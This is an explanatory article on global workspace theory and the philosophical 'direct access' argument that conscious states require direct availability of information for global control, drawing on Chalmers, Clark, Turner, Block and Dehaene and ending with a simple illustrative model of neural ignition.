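# Global workspace theory and the claim that conscious states require direct access for global control

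## What is the direct access argument?

Global workspace theory is a theory of consciousness from cognitive science, put forward by Bernard Baars in 1988. According to the theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain passes information about it to many specialised processes at once, including those for speech, memory, planning and movement. The theory is associated with a broader claim that a mental state is conscious only if it has direct access to information for global control, that is, for guiding many kinds of behaviour together. In *The extended mind argument against phenomenal intentionality*, the philosopher Cody Turner (2021) calls this claim the direct access condition and labels it QP2. He took it from David Chalmers, who had used it to explain why a notebook could hold some of a person's beliefs but none of their experience. Turner named this reasoning the direct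 access argument.

Experience, or phenomenal consciousness, is what it is like for a subject to be in a state. There is something it is like to see red or feel pain, but there is usually nothing it is like to believe that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States, which people continue to believe even while asleep. Philosophers call a belief standing (or dispositional) when the subject holds it without thinking about it, and they call a state occurrent while the subject is actively entertaining it. The distinction matters here because the first arguments that minds extend beyond the body were about standing beliefs.

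### Otto's notebook

In a 1998 article, Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark argued for the extended mind thesis, which holds that things outside the body can be parts of a person's cognitive states and processes. They relied mainly on the parity principle. According to this principle, if a part of the world does a job that everyone would readily count as thinking if it went on inside the head, then that part of the world is part of the thinking, wherever it is located.

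In Clark and Chalmers's best-known case, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes useful facts in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, and that the notebook entry is part of his belief. Karina Vold (2015), in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, lists the conditions an external resource must meet to count as part of a belief. It has to be a constant in the person's life and easy to get at, and the person has to rely on it without hesitating.

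Brie Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, breaks the reasoning into steps. Otto's standing beliefs, stored in his brain, are mental states of his. The records in his notebook play the same part in causing and explaining his behaviour as those beliefs do. Whatever plays the same causal and explanatory part as a person's mental state is also a mental state of that person, so the records are mental states of Otto's. Anything that contains some of a person's mental states is part of that person's mind, so the notebook is part of Otto's mind. Gertler accepts that the argument is valid but finds its conclusion disastrous, so she rejects the premise that standing beliefs are mental states. She holds that only occurrent states are mental without qualification, which means that neither Inga's stored memory nor Otto's notebook record is mental in that sense.

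Clark and Chalmers did not apply this argument to experience. They allowed that experience might depend only on what goes on inside the organism, and Vold quotes their remark that its extension is "far from plausible". She also saw that anyone who extends belief but keeps experience in the head needs to explain the difference, because the parity argument concerns the role an object plays and isn't specific to beliefs. If a notebook entry can play the role of a stored memory, then something outside the body might equally play the role of whatever brain process underlies an experience, and by parity part of the experience would be outside too.

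### From bandwidth to directness

Chalmers made a first attempt in 2008, in his foreword to a book by Clark. He pointed out that an Otto-style case for experience would need two people who are exact internal duplicates but differ in what it is like to be them. Such a pair is easy to describe for belief. If Otto has an internal duplicate whose notebook puts the museum on 51st Street, and the notebooks count as part of their minds, the two men believe different things. For experience, Chalmers imagined Olga and Twin Olga, but he could not find a workable story in which their experiences differed. He suggested that perhaps the physical basis of experience needs direct access to information at a very high bandwidth (rate of information flow), and our conscious connection to the environment has too low a bandwidth to provide it.

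Clark took up the suggestion a year later in *Spreading the Joy?*, where he asked whether the physical basis of some experiences might include things outside the head, and concluded that it is probably all inside. According to Vold, Clark reasoned that the body acts as a filter that lets slow signals through and blocks fast ones, so only neurons are fast enough to be part of that basis. This was supposed to be only a contingent fact about human beings.

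Vold thought the facts were against it. Computers already perform more operations per second than a brain, so neurons aren't uniquely fast. The senses also deliver information fast enough for experience to keep up with a changing scene roughly as it happens. She also asked why speed should matter only for conscious states. If it mattered for unconscious ones too, bandwidth would confine Otto's belief to his head as well. Clark's answer was that the content of a standing belief can stay the same, whereas the brain has to construct the content of experience from moment to moment.

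In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers largely conceded the point about bandwidth. An enormous amount of information travels from objects to the eye, and most of the loss happens at the eye and on the way into the brain. Bottlenecks of attention limit how much of it a person can use, but they limit the use of internal information too. So he dropped bandwidth and kept the other half of his old phrase, direct access. Since the 1990s he had argued that consciousness goes together with direct availability for global control, and he now applied this idea to information in the environment. Before such information can guide what someone does, it must travel from the object to the eye, then to the visual cortex, and then to the parts of the brain that control action. The brain processes that go with an experience are already partway between the visual cortex and the parts that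 control action.

Chalmers argues that this detour does not disqualify the notebook from being part of a belief, because belief does not require direct availability. A standing belief, even one stored in the brain in the normal way, plausibly guides action in two steps. It is available to consciousness, and through consciousness it is available for control. Otto's reading is part of the first step. Experience involves only the second step, and reading a page does not seem to fit there.

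Gertler starts from nearly the same observation but reaches the opposite conclusion about belief. She argues that the notebook changes what Otto does only by changing what he occurrently believes, so an explanation of his walk can leave the notebook out. She and Chalmers largely agree about how the notebook works, but they disagree about whether a state that affects behavior only through consciousness should count as fully mental.

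### The argument in five lines

Chalmers gave his reasoning in ordinary prose. Turner turned it into numbered premises (QP) and conclusions (QC), which run as follows with the wording slightly simplified:

- **QP1.** A mental state is extended only if it involves sensorimotor interaction with external things.
- **QP2.** A mental state is conscious only if it has direct access to information for global control.
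- **QC1.** So a mental state is both extended and conscious only if (i) it involves that kind of interaction and (ii) it has that kind of access.
- **QP3.** Nothing can meet both (i) and (ii).
- **QC2.** So extended consciousness is impossible.

QP1 is a condition on extension alone. QP2 is a condition on experience that makes no claim about location, so a neuroscientist unfamiliar with the extended mind debate could accept it. QC1 combines the two conditions, and QP3 brings them into conflict. QP3 relies on Chalmers' route from object to eye to cortex, on which anything that reaches the control systems through the senses reaches them indirectly. Someone can doubt that claim and still accept the argument's form.

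The argument's form is valid, or close to it. Let E stand for extended, S for sensorimotor interaction, C for conscious and D for direct access. If every E is S and every C is D, then anything that is both E and C is also both S and D. So if nothing can be both S and D, nothing can be both E and C.

QC2 concludes that extended consciousness is impossible, which requires premises that hold necessarily. If QP2 were only a true generalisation about the creatures that happen to exist, the argument would show that none of their conscious states is extended, but it would show nothing about other possible creatures. Chalmers presents the link as a correlation between consciousness and direct availability. If a law of nature underlies that correlation, extended consciousness is impossible wherever the law holds. Showing that the idea of extended consciousness is contradictory would require a stronger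 premise.

Read literally, condition (i) covers nearly every case of seeing. When Otto looks at his notebook, he interacts with it through his eyes and hands, and he is conscious of the page. If interaction alone ruled out direct access, QP2 would imply that his experience of the page is not conscious, which is absurd. "Involves" therefore needs the stronger meaning in Chalmers' own formulation, that external things partly constitute the mental state in virtue of the subject's sensorimotor interaction with them. On that reading, QP3 is a claim about states that have the notebook as a part, and Otto's ordinary visual experience of the page is not a counterexample. The argument is valid as long as condition (i) is read the same way from QP1 through QP3.

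### Why extension runs through perception and action

QP1 makes an important change to the definition of an extended mind. Under the 1998 definition, an external thing counted as part of a person's mind if it played the right role in driving their thinking. The philosopher Katalin Farkas objected in 2012 that this is too easy to satisfy. An example of Clark's illustrates her point. Diva loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage, and an external silicon circuit, connected directly to her brain, restores it. The circuit plays the right role, so by the old definition Diva's mind extends beyond her body. Even Fred Adams, Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Rupert, the most persistent opponents of the extended mind, accept that conclusion, so their dispute with Clark must be about something else. Chalmers compares keeping the old definition to the United States declaring victory in Vietnam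 and going home.

He considered several other repairs before settling on his own. Limiting the thesis to actual cases would make it false in a world where nobody happened to use notebooks, and its truth would vary with the date. (His colleague Ned Block likes to say that the thesis was false in 1995, when Clark and Chalmers were writing the article, but has since become true because of smartphones.) Excluding science fiction runs into the same trouble with dates, since the technology in science fiction sometimes becomes real. Farkas proposed a thesis about standing states, but that would leave out the other main case from 1998, in which Tetris players press a button to rotate a falling shape on the screen when they could have rotated it in imagination. Rotating a shape is something a person does at a moment, not a stored state.

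Otto and the Tetris player both deal with the external thing by perceiving it and acting on it, while Diva does not. Chalmers made perception and action the mark of extension, then replaced them with "sensorimotor interaction". The first wording conflicted with his and Clark's earlier suggestion that Otto's reading, seen from within the larger system of man and notebook, is not perception. The reading presumably still counts as sensorimotor interaction, since Otto uses his eyes.

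Turner restores the parity idea alongside the new clause. In his revised definition, an external thing extends a mind if and only if it plays the right functional role and the subject interacts with it through perception and action. The direct access argument uses only the interaction condition. Turner adds in a footnote that this is not a condition on having a mind in general. Diva's division is still a mental process under the revised definition, but not an extended one.

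Given this definition, QC2, the claim that extended consciousness is impossible, is weaker than it sounds. It means only that nothing becomes part of an experience through being seen, touched or handled. Chalmers accepts that part of the physical basis of experience could be outside the body. He grants that if circuits like Diva's counted as extension, cases of extended consciousness would be easy to construct, since one would only need to move the relevant brain processes into an external circuit. QP1 excludes such cases by definition.

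The new definition also leaves the extended mind thesis open to what Chalmers regards as by far the best objection to it, which is that the mind is whatever lies between perception and action. On this view, Otto's notebook is outside his mind because he has to read it, not because it is outside his skin and skull. Chalmers thinks that a defender of extended belief can resist the objection by revising common sense somewhat, because a belief can play its explanatory role on either side of the boundary between perception and the mind, but he accepts that boundary for consciousness.

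### Three conclusions and what Turner wanted them for

QC2 concerns every possible conscious state. Turner needs only the weaker premise that no actual conscious state is extended, which he calls P2. He states explicitly that his denial of extended consciousness is about states that exist. QC2 entails P2, but not vice versa. If a future device could extend someone's experience, that would refute QC2 but not P2.

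Turner then narrows the claim again in response to enactivism. His final version, P2*, is that no conscious propositional attitudes are extended. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as judging that it will rain or hoping that it won't. Enactivists hold that perceptual experience is a skilled activity, and several of them infer that the things a perceiver engages with are part of the experience's physical basis. If they are right, some actual experiences are extended and P2 is false. But enactivists typically deny that perceiving is an attitude to a proposition, so their view would not refute P2*.

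If perceptual experience does extend through sensorimotor engagement, then either QP2 or QP3 is false. P2* could still be true, but the direct access argument could no longer support it or any other conclusion. Turner would need either a different argument or a version of the direct access condition that applies only to propositional attitudes, with a reason for treating them differently. He reasonably acknowledges in closing that P2 might be true for reasons unrelated to direct access, but that possibility alone is not a reason to accept P2.

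Turner's aim in all this is to attack another theory, the phenomenal intentionality thesis. Intentionality is the property of being about something. A road sign is about the bend ahead only because people have given it that meaning, while a thought about the bend seems to have its meaning without getting it from anything else. According to the thesis, experience grounds all such original intentionality. To refute it, Turner looks for a mental state that has original intentionality but involves no experience. Otto's standing belief isn't a suitable example, since it may well get its intentionality from his occurrent thoughts.

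So he turns to an example by Giovanna Colombetti and Tom Roberts, in which a teenager named Eve writes in her diary that her parents do not listen to her. She forms her judgement as she writes, and the words on the page influence it in turn. If her judging extends into the diary, and no conscious attitude is extended, then her judging has original intentionality without being conscious, so the phenomenal intentionality thesis is false.

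This implies that Eve does not consciously experience her judgement about her parents even while she is furiously writing it down, which is hard to accept. Many readers will find it easier to believe that the diary is a tool her thinking relies on rather than part of the thinking itself, which is how Rupert treats such cases. Someone who takes this view can accept both the direct access condition and the phenomenal intentionality thesis.

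### How much the argument proves

Chalmers does "not think this is any sort of knockdown argument" against extended consciousness. Opponents of the argument can deny that consciousness requires direct availability, or argue that extended processes sometimes provide it. He offers the argument as an explanation for people who already doubt that consciousness extends. Philosophers have tried to find convincing cases of extended consciousness, but in his judgement none has won much support. That is what one would expect if experience requires direct availability and perception cannot provide it for anything in the outside world.

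Turner is somewhat bolder. He calls the argument formidable but not foolproof, and he claims for his paper as a whole only that its premises are highly plausible given certain assumptions about consciousness and extended cognition. But his five-line argument also reverses the reasoning. Chalmers can start from the shortage of plausible cases and use direct availability to explain it, whereas Turner starts from direct availability and deduces that there can be no cases. Chalmers's version gives enactivists little reason to agree, since they think there are plenty of cases and see nothing to explain. Turner's version could persuade an enactivist, but only one who has some independent reason to accept QP2. The shortage of cases cannot be that reason, because enactivists dispute it.

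## What does "direct access to information for global control" mean?

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers used the term "awareness" for a state that accompanies experience but that an outside observer could identify by what it does. He first defined it as having information that is accessible for verbal report and for the deliberate control of behaviour. He then added that the access has to be direct, because people can report plenty of facts that they aren't thinking about. He also replaced report with the control of a wide range of behaviour, because many animals that cannot report anything plausibly see things and feel pain. The revised definition was "direct availability for global control".

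### Available, direct and global

Information is available when control systems could use it now, whether or not they do. Someone reading a book also sees the edge of the table and hears traffic, and most of this has no effect on what she does or remembers. Chalmers thinks she still experiences it. Daniel Dennett calls consciousness "cerebral celebrity", meaning that contents are conscious when they occupy the brain's resources long enough to affect memory and behaviour, whereas Chalmers requires only the potential for this.

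Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, describes a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. Block thinks she experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon. Chalmers (1997), in *Availability*, replies that she could have used the information earlier but didn't. He says much the same about the flashed letters that others cite as evidence of overflow, the idea that people experience more than they can access. His reply makes the direct access condition easier to meet and harder to refute, because a critic has to show that someone could not have used a piece of information, not just that she didn't use it.

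Dreams are a hard case for this idea of availability, because dreamers plausibly have experiences yet can hardly speak or act. Chalmers suggests that the information reaches the place where control systems usually pick it up, but those systems are mostly shut down. If the motor cortex, which issues commands for movement, had been working normally, the dreamer could have acted on the dream. But "could have" needs a limit, since a person with brain damage could also have used certain information if the damage had never happened. So Chalmers needs to distinguish control systems that are switched off from information that never reaches them, and he grants that the case calls for a more careful analysis.

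The word "direct" excludes stored knowledge. When Chalmers was writing, he knew that Clinton was president and could say so whenever he liked, but the information had to be "called up" before it could affect what he deliberately did. A standing belief like this guides action in two steps, first becoming conscious and then being used for control. An experience, or a thought that someone is having right now, is already conscious and needs only the second step.

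These steps can't be individual causal links, because even a signal from the visual cortex to the speech muscles passes through many neurons. "Direct" also can't just mean "without first becoming conscious", because every conscious state would then meet the condition automatically and the word would add nothing to it.

*On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 1998) offers a more independent test of directness. The retina supplies information for control, but in principle an experimenter could stimulate the visual cortex instead and get the same signs of experience while the retina did nothing. The cortex "screens off" the retina, so the retina's contribution is indirect. Taken too far, the test would screen off the whole brain, since stimulating the nerves of the mouth might produce the words "I see red". But the subject could not also point to something red or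 remember it later, so the test has to stop at mechanisms whose stimulation still leaves the information usable in many ways. This probably won't give a sharp boundary, and Chalmers expects to find mechanisms of availability at both early and late stages of processing.

"Global" means that the information can be used in many ways. Chalmers says that if a monkey could press a bar when a red light came on but could do nothing else with the information, we would suspect a subconscious connection. The neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues trained monkeys to press bars to show what they saw. When researchers take such a press as a sign of experience, they seem to assume that the animal could have responded differently if it had learned to. Chalmers sets no minimum number of behaviours, but the more widely an animal can use the information, the more plausible it is that the animal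 experiences it. He also considers counting only voluntary control, which would rule out some unconscious reactions, but leaves this open.

### What has access to what?

Turner writes that a conscious mental state "has direct access to information". Chalmers instead says that the state carries information that control systems have access to.

Taken literally, Turner's wording would undermine his own argument. If Otto's notebook is part of one of his mental states, that state contains the museum's address, and it's hard to see how access to information could be more direct than that. The state would then involve sensorimotor interaction and also have direct access, so QP3, the premise that nothing can do both, would be false. Chalmers's wording instead concerns whether the address is directly available to the systems that guide Otto's speech and movement. It reaches them through his eyes and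 so is only indirectly available, which makes QP3 at least plausible. Turner evidently means this too, because he defends QP3 by describing the stages that outside information must pass through to reach the control system in the head. A safer wording of QP2 would be that a mental state is conscious only if the information it carries is directly available to systems for global control.

This also answers an objection from Vold, who argued that ordinary eyes give no more direct access to the environment than eyes with glasses. Chalmers replied that he was instead comparing control systems' access to information in the brain with their access to information in the environment.

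After Otto has read the page, the address is in his brain as well as in the notebook. His control systems can use the brain's copy directly, but they still need his eyes to get at the notebook's copy. So the condition has to apply to information as carried by a particular vehicle, meaning the physical state or process that carries it. Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, similarly pairs vehicle and content. He proposes that researchers look for a brain system whose contents match those of experience, so that when someone experiences horizontal lines, for example, the system represents horizontal lines.

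The information is usually about the world. Someone who sees a red book needs access to facts about the book, but she does not have to notice that she is having an experience. She doesn't even have to believe what she sees. Chalmers borrows an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a viewer sees seven raised fingers but, having no time to count, judges that there are eight. Her experience is still of seven fingers. The required information is what her visual system registered, which may differ from what she concluded.

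### What "poised" means for Block and Tye

Block introduced access consciousness in similar terms. A state is access-conscious if, because someone is in it, a representation of its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action and for the rational control of speech. Meeting all three conditions is sufficient, but Block doesn't require the one about speech because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. Whether a state meets the definition depends on the system around it, so a thought can be accessible at one time and inaccessible at another. Block compares this to his car, which is accessible to him now but won't be when his wife has it.

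Chalmers made two changes to the definition. He played down rationality, because people whose reasoning is impaired probably don't experience any less, and he made directness an explicit requirement.

Chalmers also wanted the concept for a different purpose than Block did. Block distinguished access from experience to expose a bad inference. Some writers had argued that certain brain-damaged patients lack consciousness of what is in front of them and cannot use information about it, so the function of consciousness must be to make information usable. Block objected that this attributes an obvious function of access to experience without argument. Chalmers agrees that the two concepts differ, but he thinks that with the right adjustments to the definition of access, access and experience always occur together.

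Michael Tye's PANIC theory of 1995 is named for poised, abstract, nonconceptual, intentional content. According to Chalmers, Tye requires conscious states to represent something and to be poised for the control of reasoning and action. Being poised in this sense is close to being directly available, and Chalmers expects the two proposals could be reconciled without much difficulty. They differ in that Tye treats being poised as part of what experience consists in, while Chalmers treats it as something that accompanies experience.

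### Four cases

Blindsight is the condition of the patients in Block's example. After damage to the primary visual cortex, they say that they see nothing in part of their visual field. When an experimenter makes them guess, however, some can tell a vertical line from a horizontal one, or an X from an O, far more often than chance would allow. Some also shape their hands correctly to grasp an object they say they cannot see. Yet according to the psychologist Anthony Marcel, a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. (Block warns that the example takes some licence, because these patients probably can't perceive shapes well enough to pick out a glass.)

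Block adds that the patient can reason from his guess only after he has heard himself make it and come to believe it. Much like Otto with the notebook, he has to take the information back in through his senses before he can make general use of it.

The table compares blindsight with three other cases.

| Case | Available? | Directly? | Globally? | Experience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red light that someone sees | Yes, even if she ignores it | Yes | Yes: she can name it, point to it or brake for it | Yes |
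| A light in a blindsight patient's blind area | Only for a few responses | No: he needs a prompt and a forced choice | No | Apparently none, or very faint |
| A standing belief about a capital city | Yes | No: it has to come to mind first | Yes, once it has come to mind | None until then |
| A spinal reflex that pulls a hand off a hot pan | Only for one movement | Yes for that movement, no for global control | No | None from the reflex itself |

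Only the standing belief shows why the condition needs the word "direct". A person can use the belief for almost anything, so it would meet a condition that required only availability for global control. In blindsight, access is neither direct nor global, so the case can't show which of the two matters for experience.

The reflex shows that a short route to behaviour isn't enough. Its signals run from the skin to the spinal cord and back to the arm, while the pain depends on other signals that go up to the brain. Something similar may happen in blindsight. Block describes a model by the psychologist Daniel Schacter in which these patients' visual information could go straight from a specialised module to the systems that produce responses, bypassing the executive system that controls reasoning and deliberate action. That route has fewer stages than normal vision, but it skips the one that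 would have made the information generally usable. So the information must be directly available to whatever controls behaviour as a whole.

### An assumption behind the experiments

No instrument measures experience, so researchers need a further assumption to draw conclusions about it from measurements of behaviour and brain activity. Chalmers calls such an assumption a bridging principle. The most common one is that people are conscious of what they say they are conscious of. Nobody thinks a person has to speak to be conscious, so researchers extend the principle to whatever a person could report. They can extend it again, to animals, by replacing report with global control.

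He reconstructs the search for the brain basis of consciousness as a short argument:

1. Experience occurs if and only if information is globally available (the bridging principle).
2. Information is globally available if and only if neural process N occurs (the result of experiments).
3. So experience occurs if and only if N occurs.

N might be the 40-hertz rhythm in the cortex that Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990, or the global workspace, which makes information available by broadcasting it to many processes. Only the second line of the argument comes from experiments. Chalmers bases the first on conceptual judgements about what counts as a conscious process, and on his own experience. When information is present in his consciousness, he can generally talk about it, point towards its source or press a bar in response. N can therefore never replace the test researchers used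 to find it. Chalmers says that a test tube containing a 40-hertz rhythm would almost certainly not be conscious.

### How much QP2 claims

A link between experience and direct availability could have any of four strengths:

- Necessary condition: no experience occurs without direct availability.
- Perfect correlation: no direct availability occurs without experience either.
- Law of nature: the correlation also holds in cases nobody has examined, though it could fail in a world with different laws.
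- Identity: experience simply is direct availability, as water is H2O, and no possible world contains one without the other.

QP2 makes direct access for global control a necessary condition for consciousness, but not a sufficient one. Chalmers's 1998 phrasing of the principle makes it sufficient, so that if information is directly available for global control, then it is conscious. QP2 corresponds to a different claim in *The Conscious Mind*, that where there is consciousness there is awareness. Chalmers accepts both claims, and he describes the link as "a nomic principle rather than a conceptual truth", meaning that it holds as a law of nature. He rejects identifying consciousness with awareness because he thinks that would solve the problem by fiat. Block doubts that phenomenal consciousness and access always go together, but he tells readers who are uneasy about phenomenal consciousness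 that access is a good candidate to identify it with.

Block's imaginary case of superblindsight shows why the direction matters. The patient has learned to prompt himself, and the knowledge that there is an X in his blind area simply comes to him, much as some people just know what time it is. He insists that he has no visual experience of the X. If a real patient were like this, his visual information would be available without any visual experience, so the perfect correlation would fail, and with it the law and the identity, but QP2 would be unaffected. Chalmers might reply that the information reaches control only through a conscious thought, and so is not directly available. No such patient seems to exist. The neuropsychologist Martha Farah points out that perception without awareness always turns out to be worse than normal perception.

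Only the opposite kind of case, an experience carrying information that the subject cannot directly use, would refute QP2. The direct access argument does not require availability to be sufficient for experience, but its conclusion that extended consciousness is impossible depends on direct availability being necessary for experience as a matter of law.

### Is the claim circular?

Blindsight is hard to use as an independent test of the link between access and experience. Patients respond to things they apparently don't experience, but the evidence that they don't experience them is mainly that they say they see nothing, and global control includes the ability to say what one sees. Chalmers admits that researchers decide on functional grounds whether experience is present in such cases, so the cases "can only bolster and refine" his principle. In *Availability* he welcomes counterexamples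 as chances to improve the definition until access and experience match, at least in familiar cases. A critic could fairly ask whether anything would count against a claim defended in this way.

QP2 is not true by definition, because an observer can find out whether someone needs a prompt to use a piece of information, or can use it in only one way, without first deciding whether she experiences anything. Adjusting the definition is legitimate as long as each adjustment refers to a difference that can be checked in this way. Chalmers's treatment of stored knowledge meets this condition, since recalling a fact is different from already having it in mind. His treatment of blindsight is looser. He allows that patients may have a weak sort of experience, and says that one could then relax the standards for "direct" and "global" so that they have a weak sort of awareness too. Unless something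 besides the experience fixes those standards, this makes the match between experience and awareness automatic.

The charge also weakens one defence of QP2. Anyone who uses a bridging principle to find process N can't then treat the discovery of N as evidence for the principle. Turner counts it in QP2's favour that so many researchers accept it, including Baars, Tye, Farah, and Crick and Koch. But Chalmers remarks that the search method almost forces anyone who uses it to accept some of Baars's ideas. If researchers have to use signs of access to find the basis of consciousness, it's no surprise that they find a mechanism of access, and their agreement adds little support for QP2.

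The remaining evidence is first-person. A person can check whether she experiences the information she is able to use at this moment, but she can't check for experiences she has no access to, because they would never turn up in her search. So introspection gives better support to the claim that availability is sufficient for experience than to QP2, the claim that it is necessary. Chalmers partly answers this by arguing that an experience its subject could not notice even in principle would be very odd, and that if most experiences were like that, a theory of consciousness could never get started. This is a reason to think such experiences are uncommon, but QP2 is true only if there are none.

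### Why should access come with experience?

Chalmers (1995) listed what he called the easy problems of consciousness, such as explaining how a system integrates information, reports its own states and deliberately controls behaviour. To explain these functions, it is enough to describe a mechanism that performs them. Direct availability for global control is a function of the same kind. But a mechanism seems to leave unexplained why there is anything it is like to be a system that performs these functions, which is the hard problem. The bridging principle doesn't solve this problem because it assumes the link between availability and experience.

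Chalmers argues that experience gives us no functional advantage. We can conceive of a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person that has no experience, and its mechanisms of access would work exactly as the person's do. He concludes that access already performs any function we might propose for experience. In *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism*, Braddock objects that this begs the question by assuming epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effects. He uses Block's example of mousetraps: the fact that some work without springs doesn't show that springs do nothing in the traps that have them. Similarly, a silicon robot might function without experience even if human beings depend on it. Only a zombie physically identical to a person would show that experience does nothing, and Braddock argues that nobody is entitled to assume such a zombie is possible without first assuming that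 experience has no effects.

This affects why QP2 might be true. Kriegel's *Beyond the Neural Correlates of Consciousness* sets out six possible explanations of a correlation between experience and a brain process. Either could cause the other, either could constitute the other, or some third thing could cause or constitute both. The same options apply to experience and access. If experience always produces direct access, as Braddock's suggestion might be taken to imply, QP2 is true even if other systems get access by other means. If access produces experience, QP2 needs the further assumption that nothing else can produce experience. If access constitutes experience, QP2 follows immediately.

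Kriegel suspects, but is not fully persuaded, that scientific evidence may be unable to decide between causation and constitution. One possible test is timing, since a cause normally comes before its effect, whereas H2O constitutes water and does not come before it. But to apply that test, an experimenter would have to establish when an experience began, and could do so only by relying on the subject's reports or some other sign of access.

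## How does a global workspace give information that access?

The phrase "direct availability for global control" describes what someone can do with a piece of information, but not how the brain makes this possible. Baars proposed a mechanism, the global workspace, which Chalmers calls a "particularly explicit proposal" of the kind he had in mind. Baars wanted to explain why the brain does so many things at once while a person can consciously follow so few of them.

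### Specialists and a shared exchange

Baars assumed that the brain contains many specialised processes running in parallel. Dehaene (2026), the neuroscientist who has done most to develop the theory since the 1990s, gives face recognition and spatial orientation as examples. None of these processes is conscious on its own. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* explains that each exchanges information only along the pathways that serve its own task, which lets the brain handle huge amounts of input at once. But a person has to act coherently, doing one thing after another, so something must select the most important information and share it among the processes.

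Suppose a driver is listening to the news when an ambulance comes up behind her. On Baars's theory, her brain goes through five steps:

1. Some processes identify the siren while others work out its direction, follow the road and control the steering, all unconsciously.
2. Processes with related information, such as the sound of the siren and a flash in the mirror, form a coalition. Coalitions compete to enter the workspace.
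3. The ambulance coalition wins. The workspace has a small capacity, so the news drops out of it.
4. The workspace broadcasts the information that there is an ambulance behind her to all the other processes.
5. Each receiver does what it specialises in. Memory retrieves the rule about giving way, motor planning prepares a turn of the wheel, and the speech processes could produce a remark to the passenger. Many receivers do nothing. The results can compete for the workspace in their turn.

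Broadcasting makes access global because the brain doesn't need a separate line between every pair of processes. A hundred specialists would need 9,900 one-way lines to reach each other individually, but only 200 to send to and receive from a shared exchange. Broadcasting also makes access direct in Chalmers's sense, because the driver can act on the siren without first having to recall it.

A process can receive information without using it. The siren reaches the driver's speech processes even if she says nothing. So a workspace theorist can agree with Chalmers that people are conscious of far more than they report or act on.

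The idea came from blackboard systems, an early design in artificial intelligence in which independent programs share information through a common store. In a speech recogniser of this kind, one program might post a possible syllable, and another might use it to propose a word. Neither program relies on the details of how the other works. A blackboard can hold many such proposals at once, whereas Baars's workspace carries the output of one coalition at a time.

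Baars also compared the mind to a theatre. Attention is a spotlight, and the person is conscious of whatever it lights up on the stage. The audience consists of unconscious processes that receive information from the stage, and other unconscious processes work behind the scenes to shape what appears there. The comparison conveys how little is conscious at any moment and how many processes can use it. Baars did not mean that a little self sits in the theatre and watches, because another theatre would then be needed to explain how that self was conscious. The comparison also does not require a place in the brain where everything comes together.

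### The neuronal version

Baars suggested that the workspace was a diffuse system running through the brainstem and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020) write in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* that this proposal doesn't separate a person's level of consciousness, such as being awake or drowsy, from its content, such as seeing a red rose. The brainstem part of the system controls the level, but the workspace is supposed to explain the content.

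Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed a more definite network in 1998 and, with Lionel Naccache, developed it into the global neuronal workspace hypothesis. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) began by observing that the brain can do considerable processing without consciousness, that attention is a prerequisite for consciousness, and that some tasks require consciousness. These tasks include holding on to information for a while, combining mental operations in new ways and starting intentional behaviour spontaneously.

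The hypothesis distinguishes local processors from workspace neurons. Local processors, mostly in specialised areas of the cortex, handle perception, movement, memory and evaluation. Workspace neurons connect them through long axons, the fibres that carry signals from one neuron to others. These neurons are especially common in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, but the network also includes parts of the parietal and cingulate cortex. Mashour and colleagues describe the network as a distributed "router" and deny that conscious access happens at any single point in it.

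The connections run both ways. When the driver hears the siren, signals travel from her auditory cortex to workspace neurons, which send signals back that strengthen the auditory activity. The stronger auditory activity then helps keep the workspace neurons active. This mutual strengthening is called recurrent amplification. The auditory activity takes part in the workspace by becoming part of this larger loop, without leaving the auditory cortex.

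Which areas join the loop may depend on the task. Mashour and colleagues suggest that the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, might be needed for seeing fine detail but not for simply detecting a faint spot. They also combine the theory with the idea that the brain predicts its own sensory input. On this view, workspace neurons hold a compressed summary of some part of the world and use it to send predictions back to the sensory areas. Signals from those areas then confirm or correct the summary, which can guide many processes without each one having to handle all the sensory detail.

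Dehaene and Changeux first simulated the network on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Activity in the simulated workspace rose while the network was learning the task, when the task took effort, and after errors. This fits the idea that people need the workspace when their automatic routines are not enough.

### Ignition

Later simulations explored why people see some flashes and miss others. In these models, strong enough input suddenly activates a subset of the workspace neurons together, and these neurons inhibit the rest. Dehaene and his colleagues call this ignition. The inhibition lets only one content occupy the workspace at a time, and the recurrent connections sustain the activity.

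A simple equation shows how feedback can produce a threshold. It is only an illustration, not the published model:

dx/dt = −x + S(x + I), where S(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−10(u − 0.5)))

Here x is the activity of a group of neurons, on a scale from 0 to 1, and I is the input from the senses. The term −x makes the activity decay. The function S adds activity in response to the sensory input combined with feedback from the group's own activity. S is close to 0 when its total input is well below 0.5, rises steeply around 0.5 and levels off near 1. Activity stops changing when S adds as much as decay removes.

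If activity starts near zero, an input of 0.1 leaves it at about 0.02, while an input of 0.2 drives it close to 1. The tipping point is an input of about 0.18. A small change in input there has a large effect on activity, but the same change well below it has hardly any. If the input is removed once activity is high, activity stays near 0.99 because the feedback is enough to sustain it.

The equation also shows why the input's duration and the starting level of activity matter. With the input at 0.2, activity takes about eight units of time to pass 0.5, the level above which it can sustain itself without input. If the input stops after five units, activity has reached only about 0.13 and dies away. If the input lasts for ten units, the group ignites. An input of 0.1 is too weak to ignite the group when activity starts near zero, but it is enough if activity has already reached about 0.33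 for some other reason.

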